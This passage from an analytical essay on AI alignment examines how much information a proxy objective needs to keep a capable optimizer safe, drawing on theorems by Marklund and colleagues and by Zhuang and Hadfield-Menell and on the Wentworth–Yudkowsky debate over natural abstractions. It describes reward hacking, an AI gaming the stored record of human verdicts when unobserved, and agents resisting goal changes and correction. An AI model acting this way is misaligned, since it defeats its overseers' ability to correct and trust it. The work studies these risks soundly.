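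Restricting τ to linear maps avoids the theorem, but this is justified only if networks store their variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody knows of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both claims can be true, because a network may encode a concept without using it in a computation.

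The scores also reveal little about how well the maps would work on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out examples, but these had the same structure as the training examples. They stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs. A map that gets 100% on a network with random weights has presumably learned something about these particular sentences, so its accuracy could fall sharply on others. The robust training described earlier protects only against shifts in the noise.

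### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the full argument would have an agent search increasingly hard using a causal abstraction with measured error. A brief literature search found no such experiment.

Tian and colleagues come closest to testing optimization pressure, since they increased it step by step and compared forecasts with real outcomes. But nobody measured the worst-case or average error of their encoder and predictor as an abstraction of the simulator. Their "values" are also distances to a goal image, so the experiment tests whether a machine exploits its own coarse model, not a human one. Dyer and colleagues searched through an explicit causal abstraction, but they varied the margin for the shortlist, and their four coarse communities are too few for a search to find rare errors. Zennaro and colleagues instead varied the size of the abstraction error by changing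 the reward values in their bandit problem.

None of these experiments led to a disaster, but they could hardly have done so, since a failed plan leaves a simulated agent behind a wall and a bad answer gets a low score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign, and that developers could typically fix the objective. They argue that this changes as agents become more capable. In their mathematical model, random or simple behaviour is safe and only a very competent agent causes a catastrophe. The mild results so far match what the model predicts for weak agents, but we would also see them if strong agents were harmless.

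Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They could take a coarse and a detailed epidemic simulator, like those of Dyer and colleagues, and let an agent set restrictions for every household instead of choosing among a few communities, which would give it millions of possible plans. The agent would compare 10, 1,000 or 100,000 plans in the coarse simulator, and the researchers would then run the best one in the detailed simulator. For each search, they would record the number of infections the coarse simulator forecast (P), the number in the detailed simulation, counted as the coarse model counts them (T), and a harm the coarse model leaves out, such as how many people a single overcrowded hospital turned away (U). Measuring the gap between the simulators on a large random sample of plans would show whether the average error predicts the error in the plans the search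 picks. The agent might do little harm, since six of the thirteen planners tested by Tian and colleagues seldom lost a problem they had solved.

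## Whether a small enough error bound can be obtained

Nobody has measured a worst-case error bound for a map between an AI's model of the world and human values. Some argue that nobody could, because people would have to supply far too much information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues develop this argument furthest, calculating the least information that an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

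### The price of a safe objective

Their designer has a true reward function r* (corresponding to U), which scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. An outcome is everything that happens from then on, for example every prompt, log and test result that a coding agent will ever see. Because r* is too complex to write down, the designer gives the agent a proxy r̂ (corresponding to P). The agent learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

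A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. One is the best value that an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the world or the goal. Marklund and colleagues picture an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They expect the other baseline, the value that people get from a perfectly competent agent with an arbitrary objective, to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

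Their first theorem has three main conditions:

1. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
2. What the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good it is.
3. The rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of another.

If the agent's expected true reward is to reach V†, the proxy must then contain at least this much information about the true reward:

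(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the attainability of the easiest outcome to reach, which is the average chance, over all environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could produce that outcome if it tried. The baseline b is the value from an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. KL(V† ‖ b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability b.

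For example, let V† be 0.5, b be 0.01 and p be one in a million. The KL term is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple world. Each outcome is safe (reward 1) with a probability of 1%, to use the same numbers, and otherwise has reward 0. Each is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and only the agent finds out which ones are. The proof then goes as follows:

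1. Give every outcome a random ticket number from one to a million, and draw one winning number. Only outcomes with the winning number are attainable. This leaves all the probabilities as they were.
2. Among the outcomes with the winning number, the agent picks the one with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which number will win, so the proxy needs a good favourite for a typical number.
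3. Without any information, the favourite for a given number is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits.
4. Outcomes with different numbers are independent, so bits spent on one number are useless for the others. The cheapest way to reach an average of 50% is to spread the effort evenly, which takes a million times 2.33 bits.

The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan for a million situations, only one of which will arise.

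A small enough worst-case error bound is at least as hard to obtain, if the agent can reach good outcomes. An agent whose scores are never off by more than ε does at most 2ε worse than the best outcome it could reach. A small enough ε would therefore keep it above the threshold, and the theorem applies to any proxy that does so.

However, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If people supplied it by comparing pairs of outcomes, each comparison would give at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times the 300,000 in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues. That is expensive but possible. The number of comparisons becomes prohibitive only with more extreme inputs, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.5.

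| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Least information in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 710 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues have something like the last row in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the full descriptions are. It takes a terabyte only if safe outcomes are as rare as in the last row. They may be that rare among all conceivable computer logs, since nearly all of those are random noise.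 But a single rule could exclude the noise, and then the rewards would no longer be independent.

### What a faithful abstraction would save

Marklund and colleagues relax the independence condition in a second theorem. They partition outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups.

An abstraction without translation error would supply such groups, because if τ keeps everything people care about, any two low-level states with the same description have the same true value. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already has a perfect τ and accounts only for V, the scores of the high-level states. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the easiest group to reach.

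How much this reduces the number of bits required depends on whether the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If these probabilities are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome 63% of the time, and the number of bits required drops from 2.3 million to 3.7. If either all of the outcomes are attainable or none are, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues consider the second case closer to the truth for their coding agent, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. They conclude that generalizing across outcomes is unlikely to solve the problem.

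That seems right for some goals but not others. Countless arrangements of air have a mean temperature of 21 °C, and nearly any heater can produce one of them, so p is close to 1. A cure for a particular disease might be impossible, and then every route to it would fail.

The theorem also requires many groups. The agent always ends up in one of them, so if it can't reach any group with probability above one in a million, there must be at least a million groups. Obtaining a small enough error bound is therefore demanding only if people's values distinguish at least a million kinds of outcome and no pattern connects their scores.

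### When τ leaves something out

Real abstractions do have translation error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective covers only some of the attributes people value. People want as much as possible of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The attributes its objective omits are like variables that τ drops.

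"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little and spend the freed resources on something in its objective. The paper then gives conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. Roughly, a state changed far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The result holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of attributes that leaves at least one out.

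Their example is a system that recommends content. Ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being count equally, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. (The starting values and the floor are not in their example.) The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, and it raises these by lowering the other two equally. The total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The floor at zero limits the damage.

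The model assumes that everything competes for the same resources and that the robot always gains from having more. Neither is true of the ten-cell room on a mild day. The way to reach a mean of 21 °C that uses the fewest resources also protects the pipe, and V stops rising at 100 points.

An objective can also include every variable but measure one of them badly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the paper with the phase transitions, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt classify nine flawed objectives. Some have the wrong weights, and some measure the right thing over too narrow a domain. The rest have what they call an incorrect ontology, where the objective and the true goal capture the same concept through different quantities. Scoring comfort by the mean temperature is an example.

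Even a small error may be too large, because it has to be small compared with what good behaviour earns on average. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but afterwards the agent has to spend a very long time elsewhere. The flawed objective also gives 5% of M per step for waiting at a stepping stone on the way. An agent that keeps reaching the goal averages much less than that per step, so the agent that maximizes the flawed objective never leaves the stepping stone. If each success took 1,000 steps, for instance, waiting would earn 50 times as much.

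Training can also add to ε, because the agent may not pursue the objective that people wrote, and any difference this makes to its scores increases the error. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective: it can represent only some functions, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They consider limited data the most serious because it changes the objective itself. For example, a model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may learn to recognize foliage. To limit optimization, they suggest stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

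### How structured human values are

Independent rewards are the theorem's least realistic condition, and Marklund and colleagues describe this as a limitation. If rewards were independent, knowing that 21 °C is comfortable would not help in judging 21.1 °C. With ten cells at whole-degree temperatures between −50 °C and 300 °C, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible rooms, and nobody could supply an independent score for each. But the true scores in the example follow from one sentence about the pipe in cell 10 and the comfort of the person in cell 5.

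A description of human values as a whole must be much longer, and its length depends on which concepts the AI has. A sentence about comfort stays short if the AI has a concept close to "comfortable", but if it has only temperatures, air speeds and nerve signals, someone has to define comfort in those terms.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts, matters here. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and robustly into a strong AI's own concepts, and the translation isn't very long. If it fails, the translation may be so long that people would need very high precision to instil it, or it may not exist at all. In that case, he expects people to die as soon as some superhuman agent applies enough optimization pressure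 to break the translation, and he would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that the hypothesis fails at about 10–20%.

His optimism comes from his view, described in the AXRP interview, that abstraction is mostly a fact about the structure of the world. The hope is that evolution or training selects systems whose internal organization reflects that structure. He also said that researchers don't yet have the right language to describe modular organization, so this part of the argument is still an intuition.

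Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, doubts that an AI's concepts will match ours for human values or for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Commenting on Wentworth's post, he expects an AI to have recognizable concepts for purely predictive matters, such as electrons, but expects less overlap in concepts to do with actions. He expects much less in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness is not a feature of the environment and an AI may have nothing that resembles human effort. He allows that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart, but he considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

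If he is right, the errors in τ are concentrated in the variables people care about most. An AI could agree with us perfectly about the pipe and still have nothing that corresponds well to the comfort of the person in cell 5. Testing how well it predicts physical events would be weak evidence about how well τ handles variables like comfort.

Other readers replied that predicting people also requires a model of their internals. One argued that treating people as agents with goals is an efficient way to predict what they do, so a good predictor should represent those goals. Someone objected that the goals people act on often differ from the values they profess. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both, since knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make.

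This seems to be a good reason to expect a capable AI to have some concept of human comfort, but a weaker reason to expect the AI to optimize for it. Yudkowsky raises that as a separate doubt, and Wentworth agrees that ordinary training won't reliably point an AI at any goal its builders intend. Wentworth puts his hopes in other methods.

Experiments on reward models give the pessimists modest support. Aouad and colleagues tested a formula that assumes independent rewards, and it closely matched how slowly the best achievable score rose with more data. If reward models could infer a simple underlying rule, the score would probably have climbed faster and then levelled off. But the experiments used another neural network as the standard of truth, and that network may be more or less regular than human values.

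### Which states an agent can reach

The formula requires more bits when attainability is low, even though an agent that can reach only a few states ought to be easier to make safe. This is because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be available and so has to prepare for all of them. If people know the options beforehand, p is 1 and the requirement is 2.3 bits, as in the first row of the table.

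Limiting an agent's reach helps most when it makes the agent's options predictable. Someone who installs a radiator knows roughly what states it can put the room in. A general-purpose agent might find a way to build ten vents, and when its designers write its objective, they can't tell whether it will.

It also matters where the errors lie. In the theorem's construction, good and bad outcomes are scattered at random, so no simple rule could separate them, but in the room, all the errors occur when some cell is far from the mean. People could require every cell to stay within a degree of the mean, which takes only a few bits to state, or give uneven rooms a larger error limit. Either approach works if the errors cluster and somebody knows where. In the world model that Tian and colleagues studied, the error was widespread rather than clustered.

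People can still limit the search when they can't locate the errors. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent that pays a KL penalty for departing from the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some degree of optimization pressure let the agent do better than those policies, unless the policies are always equally good. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate proportional to how much it varies among the reference policies.

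The theorem doesn't identify the right amount of pressure, and with a weak proxy the gain may be tiny. It also depends on a well-behaved proxy. A lemma in the proof implies that, for a given world and goal, a little pressure of this kind helps only if the proxy and the true value are positively correlated across the reference policies. For the million plans the correlation was −0.09, so even a slight shift of probability towards high scores in this way would make an agent do worse.

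### Whether people can judge unfamiliar outcomes

The first condition, that the designer fixes the objective in advance, is the easiest to remove. In the simple world with ticket numbers, if the designer waits until the agent knows the winning number, the agent can describe attainable outcomes one at a time and a person can judge whether each is safe. One in a hundred is safe, so finding a safe one takes 100 questions on average, compared with 2.3 million bits if the objective is fixed beforehand.

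Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could give feedback as they watch the agent act, that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or that it could learn from the environment what people want. They leave it to future work to establish when these methods prevent a catastrophe. Contract law handles a similar problem in a similar way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the parties may leave gaps on purpose and expect a third party with better information to fill them later.

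Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what such revisions can guarantee. In their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then change the robot's objective or switch the robot off. Regular checks alone aren't enough, because before the next check the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective. In the worst case, the best choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

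They get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in its objective. At every check, the person updates the objective to include whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, true value is then certain to rise until the most valuable attributes are equally worth having. In the recommendation example, the total would climb from 18 to 20 and stop there. If people first checked after revenue and engagement had passed about 6.7, the total would already be below 18.

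If the robot can also hold every attribute outside its objective constant, regular updates lead to the best possible state. But a robot can hold constant only what it can identify, and in the room it would have to know everything that τ leaves out.

The person in this model sees the true state of every attribute. Someone who sees only τ's description would approve the room at 1 °C, so the AI has to describe outcomes in more detail than τ does.

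More detail helps only if people judge it accurately, and when safe outcomes are rare, even a low error rate can make many approved outcomes unsafe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and people approve all of those but also wrongly approve 1% of the unsafe ones. Of every 10,000 outcomes, they would approve 100 safe ones and 99 unsafe ones, so the first approved outcome would be unsafe about half the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it would be unsafe about 9% of the time. These figures assume that the agent presents outcomes in random order. If it looks for outcomes that people are likely to approve, their approval becomes one more proxy under optimization pressure.

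A related worry is that an AI's scores may have nothing to do with what people think once it acts on its own and nobody is checking. During training, each human verdict is also stored as text on a computer, and an AI with a detailed enough model of the world might learn to predict the text instead of the judgement behind it. Tests with the same set-up couldn't reveal this, because the text and the judgement always agree there. They can differ once no one is giving verdicts. Keeping a person involved in every decision would prevent this, but it would be slow and wouldn't help with plans too complicated for that person to follow.

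All these remedies also require the agent to keep accepting new objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder people's ability to change its goal. Maier and colleagues expect strong optimization to favour agents that do hinder it, because an agent that people can restrict or modify tends to score lower on its current objective. People could try to train the agent to be corrigible, but corrigibility is one of the concepts that Yudkowsky doubts an AI would share.
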